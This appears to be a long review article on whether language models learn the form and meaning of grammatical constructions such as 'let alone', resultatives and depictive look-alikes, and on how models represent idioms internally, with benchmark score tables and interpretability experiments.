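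A bias towards one colour could explain why the models scored so far below 25 percent, and it is a simpler explanation than that they had the meaning backwards. Chance is 25 percent only if the answers for the two colour orders are independent. If "let alone" nudged a model towards calling green crates heavy, whichever crate came first, the model would get one order right and the other wrong, and score zero on the item. The differences in score were also very close to zero, so the models had hardly any preference.

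Scivetti and colleagues then trained new models without "let alone" and three related phrases ("much less", "never mind" and "not to mention"). Accuracy on the three tests of form was still 92 to 98 percent. Removing about 70,000 sentences, most of them with "more than" or "less than", lowered it only to between 85 and 92 percent. But when they removed every sentence containing "let", or every one containing "alone", accuracy fell to zero for joined clauses and to about 5 percent for "it is".

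The researchers infer that the models combine what they know about the two words separately. If so, the tests of form may not measure knowledge of the construction itself. "Let alone I couldn't lift" could be improbable just because "let" is rarely followed by "I". The negation test is also doubtful, because models that had never seen either word still passed it 63 percent of the time. They may have passed because English speakers tend to use "or" instead of "and" after a negative, so removing "not" makes the "and" sentence more natural.

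### Tiny rocks and huge rocks

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (May 2026), by Scivetti and a partly different team, raises an objection to the meaning test. The colors orange and green don't suggest that one crate is heavier than the other. A model might know that "let alone" ranks two things and still fail because it can't find a scale to rank them on. People can accept an arbitrary ranking, and GPT-4.1's score shows that a language model can too, but a smaller model might succeed only when the scale is obvious.

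The new test therefore used adjective pairs from four scales: small to large, bad to good, ugly to beautiful, and dim to bright. It covered "let alone" and the three related phrases, with about 3,500 sentence pairs for each. A typical item begins "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and continues with a statement that lifting a tiny rock is either "easier" or "harder" than lifting a huge one.

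An obvious scale creates a new problem, because a model can prefer "easier" just from knowing about rocks. The researchers controlled for this by replacing "let alone" with "or", which doesn't rank the rocks. For each context, they calculated a difference of surprisals:

D(context) = surprisal(implausible follow-up | context) − surprisal(plausible follow-up | context)

A model is right if D is larger after "let alone" than after "or", so chance is 50 percent. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

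| Context | Surprisal of "harder" | Surprisal of "easier" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let alone" | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| "or" | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

The model in this example prefers "easier" in both contexts, which it could do from knowledge of rocks alone. It passes because "let alone" strengthens the preference by 1.5. If D were 3 in both contexts, the model would fail despite preferring the true statement each time. The researchers also balanced the items so that a model couldn't benefit from a general preference for the word "easier" or for a particular order of the two rocks.

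They tested 36 models. Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or near chance on meaning, and most larger ones did better. The table gives average accuracy for the four phrases in percent. Chance is 50% in both columns.

| Model | Parameters | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 125 million | 99.3 | 61.7 |
| Ettin, masked (2025) | 150 million | 94.8 | 78.0 |
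| Ettin, masked (2025) | 400 million | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Pythia (2023) | 410 million | 99.4 | 52.0 |
| OPT (2022) | 6.7 billion | 97.0 | 63.1 |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 7 billion | 96.0 | 60.6 |
| Pythia (2023) | 12 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Across all the models, meaning accuracy rose with size, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But Ettin passed with just 400 million parameters, while a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion scored only 63.9. The amount of training text had no clear effect once the researchers took size into account.

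A harder set of items put the construction in conflict with common sense. Someone who says "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that has learned the meaning of "let alone" should assign this conclusion a higher probability after that sentence than after the version with "or". The largest Pythia model learned to do this, though its final score was lower than on the sensible items. This is the best evidence in the study that a model can get the ranking from the construction and not only from the adjectives.

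The paper also states that every model trained on a human-scale amount of text failed the meaning test, but its tables don't include scores for such models. The smallest training set they list has 3 billion tokens. Other evidence is consistent with the claim, though. The small models in *CxMP* did little better than chance on a different test of meaning. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more text, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did.

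### Nine constructions at once

In *CxMP* (February 2026), Miyu Oba and Saku Sugawara compared nine constructions with a single method. They had GPT-5 write sentences from templates, then added correct and incorrect follow-ups, for a total of about 43,000 pairs. The table gives one example of each construction, with names filled in. The last column shows the percentage of cases in which at least two of three people chose the correct follow-up.

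| Sentence | Correct follow-up | People |
|---|---|---|
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. | 97 |
| The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma. | The one who becomes stronger is Lisa. | 100 |
| Lisa covered Emma with a coat. | The one who received the coat is Emma. | 97 |
| Lisa pushed her way into the room. | She did so while moving. | 98 |
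| Lisa kicked at the ball. | Whether the ball was affected is unclear. | 68 |
| Lisa bought Emma a gift. | The one who received the gift is Emma. | 100 |
| Lisa pulled Emma out of the water. | The one who got moved is Emma. | 97 |
| Lisa pushed Emma awake. | The one who became awake is Emma. | 99 |
| Lisa ran into Emma. | The one who moved is Lisa. | 99 |

The majority of people's answers matched the answer key on 96.65 percent of the 896 items in this check. The exception is the "kicked at the ball" construction, where people often disagreed with the key, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that it doesn't grasp the meaning.

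A model is correct if it gives a higher total probability, divided by length, to the sentence with its correct follow-up than to the sentence with the incorrect one. In the Pythia series, performance on most constructions began to improve at around 1.4 billion parameters, but performance on "let alone" and "the X-er the Y-er" improved substantially only in the largest models. Even Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters, did poorly on some constructions. Versions of Llama trained to follow instructions did better on argument structure constructions, such as "bought Emma a gift", but worse on "let alone" and "the X-er the Y-er".

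GPT-5's success on most of the constructions isn't strictly comparable with these results, because Oba and Sugawara couldn't access its probabilities and had to prompt it for answers. GPT-5 also had an advantage because it wrote the test sentences, and a language model, apparently GPT-5 itself, then removed any pair whose follow-up it judged not to match. The human check shows that the remaining items are mostly sound, but the filter probably removed some that GPT-5 would have got wrong.

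Mid-sized models often did very well on one version of a question and very badly on another. For instance, a model might correctly choose "Gianna" as the person who provided a receipt in "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", but also choose "Gianna" as the person who received it. Always choosing the first name gives a perfect score on one question and zero on the other. Oba and Sugawara found that these gaps started small, grew, and then shrank during the training of two OLMo 2 models. They interpret this as a progression from guessing to shortcuts to more accurate judgments.

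In their test items for "the X-er the Y-er", the right answer is always the first person mentioned, even after the researchers swap the names. A model that copies the first name would therefore get a perfect score, much as the OPT models did in 2023. This shortcut could partly explain why large models improved on this construction.

### The same patterns with made-up words

The words in the *CxMP* sentences provide many clues to their meaning. For example, anyone who knows "bought" and "gift" can guess who received the gift without knowing the double-object pattern. Oba and Sugawara therefore replaced the content words with made-up ones that look like English, and kept words like "the" and endings like "-ed". They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four patterns: double-object, caused-motion, resultative and intransitive motion ("ran into Emma").

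Scores dropped sharply for all four patterns but stayed slightly above chance. The drop was smaller for caused motion and intransitive motion, which contain a preposition such as "into". The model evidently relied mostly on the words in the original sentences, though it got some information from the patterns.

*CxMP* contrasts this with people, citing a 2006 experiment in which Edward Kako used sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". People's judgments about such sentences largely matched the meanings linguists assign to the patterns. But Kako's participants didn't take the same test as Llama, so the two results don't show how large the gap is. Oba and Sugawara also acknowledge that made-up words may hide some of what a model knows.

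### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* concludes that medium-sized models can learn the meaning of rare constructions, whereas *CxMP* stresses how much such models lack. Some of the disagreement comes from the test items. "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" has the same weakness as the coloured crates, since nothing about the names suggests that Emma is harder to help. A model has to infer the whole ranking from the construction, whereas the words "tiny" and "huge" already provide most of it.

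The control with "or" makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 3-bit bias toward one follow-up, and "let alone" shifts its preference by 1 bit toward the right answer. The model then prefers the right answer by 4 bits if the bias favours it, but still prefers the wrong answer by 2 bits if the bias favours that one. *CxMP* would count one success and one failure. The other study subtracts the preference after "or", which removes the bias and leaves a 1-bit shift in both cases, so it would count two successes.

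A high score in that study therefore means that "let alone" reliably moves the model's expectations in the right direction, not that the model would usually reach the right conclusion. *CxMP* comes closer to measuring conclusions, but it can miss knowledge that a stronger tendency outweighs.

The studies also calculate probabilities differently for masked models. *CxMP* scores every word in both sentences, while Scivetti's team scores only the word that differs, such as "easier" or "harder". This difference seems to matter less. When Scivetti's team rescored their masked models using all the words, the Ettin model with 400 million parameters fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent, and RoBERTa-large from 66.9 to 65.8.

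The choice of models matters too. Four medium-sized or smaller models appear in both studies, with similar average scores:

| Model | *CxMP*, nine constructions | "Let alone" and related phrases |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 54.4% | 52.0% |

The close match may be partly a coincidence, because the averages cover different constructions. Still, neither study found much understanding in these four models. The evidence that medium-sized models understand such constructions comes largely from newer ones such as Ettin, which *CxMP* didn't test.

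### Form first, meaning later

Both studies found that models learn form long before meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tested 19 versions of the largest Pythia model saved during training. Accuracy on the form of "let alone" and related constructions peaked early. Scores on BLiMP, a large collection of grammatical minimal pairs, also levelled off before accuracy on meaning rose above chance.

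Oba and Sugawara found the same order in OLMo 2. The models reached about 80 percent on BLiMP after some 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two after that. Their *CxMP* scores kept rising slowly until the end of training, at 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

The delay also appears outside constructions. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which test whether a model can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do.

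The tests of meaning are also harder for reasons unrelated to the construction. A model can reject "let alone I couldn't lift a huge one" just by assigning it a low probability, but the meaning test requires it to connect two sentences, interpret "easier" and "harder", and use some knowledge about lifting rocks. A model could therefore learn what "let alone" means some time before it passes this test. The results show the order in which models pass the tests, but they probably overstate the delay in learning the meaning.

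The two Ettin models whose training the researchers followed improved sharply early in training on sensible items, such as the tiny and huge rocks, but didn't stay above chance on the absurd ones until much later. They may have started with a limited understanding of the construction that worked only when the conclusion was already plausible.

Frequency and ambiguity may also matter. The largest Pythia model learned "let alone" more steadily than the other three phrases, which peaked later. "Let alone" occurs as a construction more often than the other three, and it is also the least ambiguous. In samples of 100 uses of each phrase from a corpus of American English, "let alone" was the construction all 100 times, compared with 44 for "much less", 38 for "not to mention" and 31 for "never mind".

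To look for other knowledge that might help, the researchers calculated how much the Pythia model improved on each test between consecutive saved versions. Gains on the meaning of the four phrases had almost no correlation with gains on their form. They had a correlation of 0.48 with gains on questions about physical relations, a topic in EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. That would make sense if a model needs to know about size and weight before it can learn what "let alone" implies about rocks. But the 19 versions allow only 18 comparisons, and the researchers looked at several topics, so a correlation of this size could be chance. They also note that they didn't test how a model handles "let alone" when its training text lacks this kind of knowledge.

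## Whether large models reason correctly from constructions

Most of the tests of "let alone" and similar phrases compared the probabilities of two follow-up sentences. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for their largest models, so researchers ask those models questions in words instead. A common format is natural language inference, in which the model reads sentence A and decides whether sentence B must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

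For example, "He hammered the metal flat" entails "The hammering caused the metal to become flat", contradicts "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", and is neutral toward "The metal was copper". The right answers seem to depend on the meaning of the resultative pattern, but a model could also guess them from knowing what hammers do to metal. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of question for "I was so happy that I cried".

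### Picking out instances

An earlier approach was to ask models to recognise constructions. For *A Construction Grammar Corpus of Varying Schematicity*, Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) collected 524 sentences, with at least 50 for each of ten constructions. They left out the most typical verbs, such as "give" in the double-object pattern and "make" in the resultative, because those verbs already express the pattern's meaning.

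Each prompt contained the name of a construction, one example and an instruction to pick the three instances out of six sentences. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent. The table shows the scores in percent for prompts with a randomly chosen example.

| Example | Fixed words | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these arguments is notably strong, let alone conclusive | let alone | 98 | 100 |
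| Haven't even compiled it, much less tested it | much less | 70 | 97 |
| The longer this goes on, the worse his odds get | the, the | 79 | 96 |
| He whistled his way through the crowd | way | 67 | 90 |
| She kicked at the ball | at | 89 | 99 |
| They heaped their plates with food | with | 66 | 85 |
| Firefighters cut the man free | none | 57 | 62 |
| The fly buzzed into the room | none | 55 | 61 |
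| They laughed the actor off the stage | none | 57 | 59 |
| She kicked me the ball | none | 47 | 67 |

Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi concluded that both models, now mainly of historical interest, could recognise constructions with fixed words but not fully open ones. The trend is clear, but a model can find "let alone" by looking for those two words, and fully open constructions have no fixed words to look for.

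The low scores also depended on the prompt. Adding one solved example raised GPT-4's score on the double-object pattern from 67 to 82 percent, though it didn't help with the resultative. Replacing the random example of caused motion with a short, typical one lowered GPT-4's score from 59 to 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the typical examples drew the models' attention to the topic of the sentence. Dunn and Eida later used the same format to show that GPT-4 would pick out instances of constructions that don't exist.

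As the researchers acknowledge, sorting sentences on request is different from using what they mean.

### Same form, different meaning

*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi et al., 2025) uses inference questions to test two abilities separately. The first is understanding a common pattern when its words are unusual, as in "The jackhammer pounded us deaf". The second is noticing when a sentence has the same form as a common pattern but a different meaning. "I bought the apples fresh" looks like "He hammered the metal flat", but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. Linguists call this a depictive sentence because the adjective describes the state of the apples when they were bought.

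To test understanding of unusual instances, the researchers wrote 435 items for eight of the ten constructions, mostly using sentences from the earlier corpus. For the other ability, they wrote 99 items with look-alikes of five patterns:

| Common pattern | Look-alike | Mistake from applying the common meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I brushed my hair smooth | A famous emperor buried scholars alive | Burying made the scholars alive |
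| Marco grabbed at the ladder railing | Other units exploded at this complex | The complex was what the units tried to explode |
| We exported nickel to the United States | I introduced her to my boss | The introduction moved her somewhere |
| Armed troops marched to the substations | They're listening to the same podcast | They travelled to the podcast |
| Samsung flooded the market with advertising | I use a mouse with my left hand | The mouse ended up containing a hand |

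The next table gives accuracy in percent. The models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o1-preview, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, was tested on only some of the 435 items.

| | Unusual instances | With three solved examples | Look-alikes | With three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 79 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 96 | 58 | 57 |
| o1-preview | 90 | 90 | 46 | 45 |
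| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 73 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 91 | 52 | 50 |
| People | 90 | | 83 | |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on resultatives, although GPT-4 could barely pick them out of a list. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that a low score for picking out constructions is weak evidence of how well a model understands them.

All the models did much worse on the look-alikes. The drop of over 40 percent in the paper's abstract is o1-preview's fall from 90 to 46. GPT-4o's score fell by 30 points and the human score by 7. With 99 items, GPT-4o's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap between it and the human score.

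One of GPT-4o's errors is what the researchers expected. Given "I bought the apples fresh", it answered that "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them" was a contradiction. That answer would be right if the first sentence meant that buying the apples had made them fresh.

The human scores measure how often a few of the paper's co-authors agreed with the colleague who wrote the answer key. For the unusual instances, the team revised the statements until agreement reached 90 percent. A second author disagreed with the key on about one in six of the look-alikes, so some of those items may not have a clear answer.

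### Understanding the sentence or the question?

A model can interpret a sentence correctly and still choose the wrong label. One look-alike item pairs "He spoke to the workers on the street corner" with "He changed locations by speaking", and the answer key labels the pair "contradiction". A model might answer "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't rule out the second. This would count as an error even though the model hadn't mistaken speaking for a way of travelling. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish such errors from the error in the apples example.

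GPT-4o's accuracy fell for all five patterns, including the one with sentences like "They're listening to the same podcast". GPT-4o is unlikely to have misunderstood such ordinary sentences very often, so the labels or the odd statements probably caused some of the errors.

The instructions may also have contributed. The written guidelines for people explained that both sentences describe the same scenario at the same time. The prompts for the models defined the three labels but left out this assumption, which can change the answer. For example, "A man inspects a uniform" contradicts "The man is sleeping" only if both describe the same moment.

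Prompt wording also affected scores on the look-alikes more than scores on the unusual instances. Across seven versions of the prompt, each with three solved examples, GPT-4o scored between 46 and 57 percent on the look-alikes and between 92 and 96 percent on the unusual instances. Scivetti and colleagues report that models did better on the unusual instances when people wrote the statements freely instead of following templates.

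Unfamiliarity with the labels can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added three solved examples from a general inference dataset, which uses the same labels, the scores hardly changed. Examples from their own set of unusual instances raised Llama 3 70B from 74 to 91 percent on other items of that kind. They conclude that their items test a different kind of knowledge about meaning, but their examples also showed the models how the templates work. The same examples didn't help with the look-alikes, perhaps because they illustrated only the common patterns.

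More reasoning didn't help either. On the look-alikes, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, and asking GPT-4o to explain its answer step by step lowered its score from 58 to 43 percent. This may be because longer reasoning makes a model more likely to decide that a strange statement isn't strictly impossible. Counting how often each model answered "neutral" would help test this.

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a parallel from verb tenses. "She was building a house" doesn't entail that she built it, but models often conclude that she did. They reasoned better about crossing, even though their internal vectors for "was crossing" and "crossed" differed slightly less than those for "was building" and "built". The study suggests that the models represent whether an event was finished, but that a strong expectation that builders finish their work overrides this when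 the models answer. This remains a hypothesis, because two vectors can differ without either encoding whether the event was completed. If it is right, a model could also draw a wrong inference about a look-alike after registering the difference in form or meaning.

### Training on thousands of examples

Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, asked whether fine-tuning would help models with the look-alikes. They built ConTest-NLI, a collection of artificial sentences for the same eight constructions. The abstract gives its size as 80,000 sentences, but the body of the paper describes a balanced set of 32,000 inference items, 4,000 for each construction.

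A program filled hand-written templates with moderately common words and generated three statements for each sentence. For example, "The artist filled the gallery with vibrant paintings" entails that the gallery contained paintings, contradicts the statement that it had none, and leaves open whether the artist painted in a nearby studio. No verb in a construction's test items appeared in its training items, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising verbs.

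One of the researchers checked 100 items and found that 99 contained the right construction and 94 had the right label. But many items were repetitive or too easy. The entailed statement was sometimes almost a copy of the original sentence, and the contradictory one often just used a word with the opposite meaning. Some sentences made little sense, such as one that ranks getting a robot to succeed against "the knapsack".

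The abstract also reports accuracy of 88 percent on natural data and 64 percent on adversarial data. These are GPT-4o's scores on the two older, hand-written sets, not on the new sentences. The 64 percent is its accuracy on look-alikes, for which *Beyond Memorization* reports a GPT-4o score of 58 percent.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on the new items and tested them on the hand-written sets. They couldn't easily fine-tune GPT-4o, so they put three of the new items in its prompt. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the models were given the new items.

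| Model | Method | Unusual instances | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning | 57 → 66 | 33 → 39 |
| Mistral 8B | fine-tuning | 49 → 63 | 36 → 37 |
| GPT-4o | three examples in the prompt | 88 → 91 | 64 → 65 |

Training on artificial sentences improved results on real sentences with the same constructions. Mistral gained 14 points, more than the "up to 9%" stated in the abstract. The gains on look-alikes were much smaller. Llama gained 6 points on them, or about six items, from a starting score of 33 percent, which is what guessing would give.

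Mackintosh and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models don't acquire constructional meanings that they can transfer. The training items covered only the common patterns, not depictives or the other look-alikes. Training on thousands of sentences like "The chef chopped the carrots thin", where the action always causes the result, gave a model no new evidence for interpreting "I bought the apples fresh" differently. If anything, one might have expected its interpretation to get worse.

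A fairer test of transfer would train a model to distinguish some of the pairs, such as "hammered the metal flat" and "bought the apples fresh", and then test it on other pairs, such as "grabbed at the railing" and "exploded at this complex". The experiment also used only two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, so it can't show what larger ones would learn.

### Do models extrapolate from their training data?

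Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), who ran these tests, offer a general explanation for the mixed results in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They reject both the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely produce likely sequences of words and the view that large models have developed advanced reasoning like that of people.

They propose instead that a model solves a task by extending patterns from its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can answer 12, because the examples point to a kind of addition that adds one to each sum. A model trained to follow instructions can often find the relevant pattern from a description of the task alone.

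Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, apply this idea to constructions:

1. Fixed words such as "let alone" point the model to the relevant training data, so it recognises the construction easily.
2. Common open patterns occur so often in training that the model can extend them to unusual words, as in "The jackhammer pounded us deaf".
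3. A look-alike points to the same training data as the common pattern, so the model applies the common meaning and gets it wrong.

In an experiment with invented idioms, GPT-4o was given a definition and one example of "winking at pringles", which meant indulging in frivolity, and could then interpret new uses of it. It inferred that a meeting probably achieves little if everyone there is "winking at a bunch of chips". But GPT-4o and o1 had trouble with sentences that combined two invented idioms, while people consistently understood them.

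The account is informative only if it rules something out. Bonial and colleagues write that it would be "incomplete" if a model could still apply knowledge to new problems when the context prevented its training from helping. They classify GPT-4o's success with the invented idiom as extrapolation because the prompt supplied the definition, though it seems close to such a case, since nobody had used "winking at pringles" that way before.

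They also argue that a test can show true application of knowledge only if extrapolation couldn't explain the success. This makes the account hard to refute unless there is some independent limit on what extrapolation can do, because any success or failure can be explained by whether the model's training contained the relevant patterns. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial explain Li and colleagues' sorting experiment in a similar way, suggesting that larger models group sentences by pattern because they can extrapolate from training that the smaller models lack.

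Bonial and colleagues also make two predictions. The first is that prompt changes that preserve the task should affect the results more than changes that remove the cue to the relevant training. This seems backwards, because on their account removing the cue should affect the results most. The second is that scores should vary a lot when the training offers only weak or ambiguous guidance. GPT-4o's scores fit this prediction, since rewording the prompt moved them by 11 points on the look-alikes and only 4 on the unusual instances. But scores near 100 percent have little room to vary, and any explanation of why the look-alikes are difficult would predict the same pattern.

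A stricter version of this account would predict a model's errors from counts of its training text. If the text pairs a form with one meaning much more often than another, the model should tend to choose the common meaning. Consistently correct answers about the rarer meaning, across many prompts and unusual words, would be evidence against the account. Researchers could make these counts for models with public training data. *Beyond Memorization* didn't count the look-alikes but assumed they were less frequent than the patterns they resemble, which is doubtful for phrases like "listening to the same podcast". Counts could also test the paper's claim that the look-alikes have no single typical verb, unlike the resultative, which has "make".

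The account also suggests that a model trained mostly on English will carry English patterns into other languages. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study from November, tests whether multilingual models do this or prefer each language's own way of expressing a meaning.

Much of the evidence for the account is old. The paper was last revised in October 2026, but one of its main examples of failure is a 2023 test of recognising social blunders. The best models on that test, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82. The paper applies its account to models that reason before answering, but not to agents or to models that use tools.

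It is unknown whether the newest models still confuse the look-alikes with the common patterns, because there appear to be no published results on the look-alikes for models released in 2026. GPT-5 did well on most of *CxMP*, but the nine constructions tested there don't include depictives like "I bought the apples fresh". In the 2026 tests with words like "asleep", GPT-5.4 had to choose between phrasings, not draw conclusions.

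## How patterns that exceed the sum of their parts are represented inside a model

If a model takes "I bought the apples fresh" to mean that buying made the apples fresh, it has presumably learned a meaning for sentences like "He hammered the metal flat". Its answers don't show how it represents that meaning. Researchers have studied how models represent patterns by editing their internal activations, though mostly with idioms and ordinary patterns such as questions.

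### Two ways of not being compositional

"Kick the bucket" and "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" both have meaning that their words don't supply. In the idiom, neither "kick" nor "bucket" contributes recognisably to the meaning "die". In the cappuccino sentence, every word keeps its usual meaning, but the sentence pattern adds that the sneeze made the foam move.

The cappuccino sentence is compositional if the caused-motion pattern counts as one of its parts, because its meaning then follows from the words plus the pattern. The same pattern contributes the same meaning to "He hissed air through his clenched teeth", so treating it as a part explains many sentences. A linguist could also treat "kick the bucket" as a single part, but that would explain only sentences that use that idiom. Whether a sentence is compositional therefore depends partly on what a theory lists as parts. On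 Müller and Wechsler's account, the cappuccino sentence is also compositional, because a derived verb "sneeze" supplies the extra meaning.

Linguists call some idioms decomposable because their words correspond to parts of the idiom's meaning. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to the secret, although neither word has that meaning in most other sentences.

### Storage and assembly

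A model could handle a pattern by storage or by assembly. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026) defines storage as retrieving a whole representation from memory instead of computing it. English speakers could build "I don't know" from its words every time, but they may also retrieve it whole. For a pattern whose words can vary, a model would have to store a template with slots. With assembly, the model would build the representation using mechanisms it also uses for other patterns.

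People seem to do both, depending on frequency. The same paper cites a 2016 study by Morgan and Levy of pairs like "bread and butter", in which people followed general tendencies for rare pairs, such as putting the shorter word first, and the pair's usual order for common ones. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) similarly concludes that the representations of words in Pythia models and models trained on BabyLM text are "both abstract and holistic".

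The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers edit a model's activations. If the model stores each pattern separately, disabling whatever retrieves one pattern, or applying an edit learned on it, should have little effect on the others. If the model assembles patterns from shared mechanisms, both the damage and the edit should carry over to related patterns. The results could also be mixed, because a model might use the same components to look up many separately stored items, so two idioms can depend on the same component even if the model doesn't assemble their meanings.

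Models need something like storage even for single words, because they receive many words in pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in the early layers of two Llama models, the activations at the last piece of a word or name lose information about the separate pieces. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the whole word can usually be recovered from the activations at the last piece after three to five layers, but for 23 percent of multi-piece words it can never be recovered.

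In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama-2-7B to two steps in layer 1. Attention first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The layer's MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, then combines the signal with the last piece. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* suggests that idioms like "break a leg" may be units of the same kind.

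### Removing an idiom's figurative meaning

Earlier research also suggested that models treat idioms as units. According to *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025), Dankers and colleagues (2022) found that translation models treat idioms much like single words, and Haviv and colleagues (2023) located the stored idioms in the early layers.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests 245 idioms that also have a plausible literal meaning, using unfinished sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A figurative reading should make a next word like "old" or "sick" more likely, while a literal reading should favor "angry" or "mad". For each idiom, the researchers chose 20 words of each kind with the help of a larger model, then added up the probabilities of each set to get a figurative score and a literal score.

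They removed components of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time by replacing each component's output at the idiom's words with its average over all the idiom sentences. Removing the attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Removing the early MLPs had a similar effect, but removing components from layer 4 onwards had little. Layer 1 mattered less for "He would die because he was so", so its role is at least partly specific to idioms.

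The rise in the literal score is consistent with the model using both stored and assembled meanings. The early layers appear to retrieve "die" for the whole phrase. Without their contribution, the model can still assemble the literal meaning from "kick" and "bucket".

Attention in each layer has several parallel units called heads. Oh and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their removal weakened the figurative reading and strengthened the literal one. They selected 20 heads, 19 of them in layers 0 to 4, and copied the output of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average, and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

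This comparison is less convincing than it looks because 14 of the 20 random heads were in layer 5 or later, where the study had already found that removing components hardly matters. Random heads from the early layers would have been a fairer control. The effect also varied greatly between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score.

### What happens to the literal meaning

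The model keeps the literal meaning. To predict the next word, it has to move information from the idiom to "so", the last word of the sentence. It can do this directly or through "because", the first word after the idiom.

To separate the routes, Oh and colleagues copied in activations from paraphrases that used "die" or "kick the container". They changed the activations either at "because" or at the idiom, and in the second case they restored the original activations at "because". The table shows the largest fall in each score.

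| Route changed | Fall in literal score | Fall in figurative score |
|---|---|---|
| By way of "because" | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Directly from the idiom | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the direct route mainly carries the literal meaning and that the route through "because" mainly carries the figurative one. Their results support the first claim better than the second, since the figurative score fell by the same amount for both routes.

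The model also seems to retrieve the figurative meaning even when the context rules it out. The researchers placed the idioms after sentences such as "The vending machine ate his coins", which favours the literal reading, and kept only the cases in which the model followed the context. Removing the MLP in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33. Removing the attention in layers 3 to 7 strengthened the figurative reading, so those layers apparently help the context to override the idiom. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models gave broadly similar results.

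### The same heads, but no common idiom signal

Gomes studied eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a different method. For "That was a piece of cake", he compared the activations at the last word with those for "That was easy". He also tested altered versions, such as "That was a slice of cake", which keep most of the literal meaning but lose the idiom. By layer 4, the similarity to "That was easy" was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered versions.

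To find out which connections produce this difference, Gomes replaced each connection's value, one at a time, with its value from an altered sentence. If the similarity changed by more than a small threshold, he kept the connection as part of the idiom's circuit. Information passed between the idiom's words mostly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared one or more layers later. Nearly all of this happened at the idiom's last word. "A piece of" doesn't always end in "cake", so it would make little sense for the model to retrieve the idiom earlier.

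One head in layer 2 had a sizeable effect on six of the eight idioms. An attention head compares a "query" vector at one word with a "key" vector at another, and attends more when their product is larger. Gomes used these products to test whether the head responds to a general sign that a phrase is an idiom. If it did, the query for "bucket" should match the key for "hit", from "hit the sack", about as well as the key for "kicked". The products ranged from 70 to 81 for the four matching pairs he tested and from 0 to 50 for mismatched pairs.

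The head therefore handles many idioms but detects each by its own words, as one would expect if a model used a shared mechanism to retrieve separately stored items. The wording doesn't have to match exactly, though. When he replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average product with "kicked" was still 66, compared with 72 for the original.

Gomes studied only how information passes between words, not the processing at each position. The study therefore doesn't show how the model gets from "kicked the bucket" to "died", the step where stored knowledge would matter most. He also chose the thresholds partly by judgment.

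Neither idiom study included familiar phrases with ordinary meanings, such as "wash the dishes". If the same early components also bind the words in those phrases together, those components may respond to familiar word combinations in general. That would still be evidence that the model stores word combinations, but not that it has a special mechanism for idioms.

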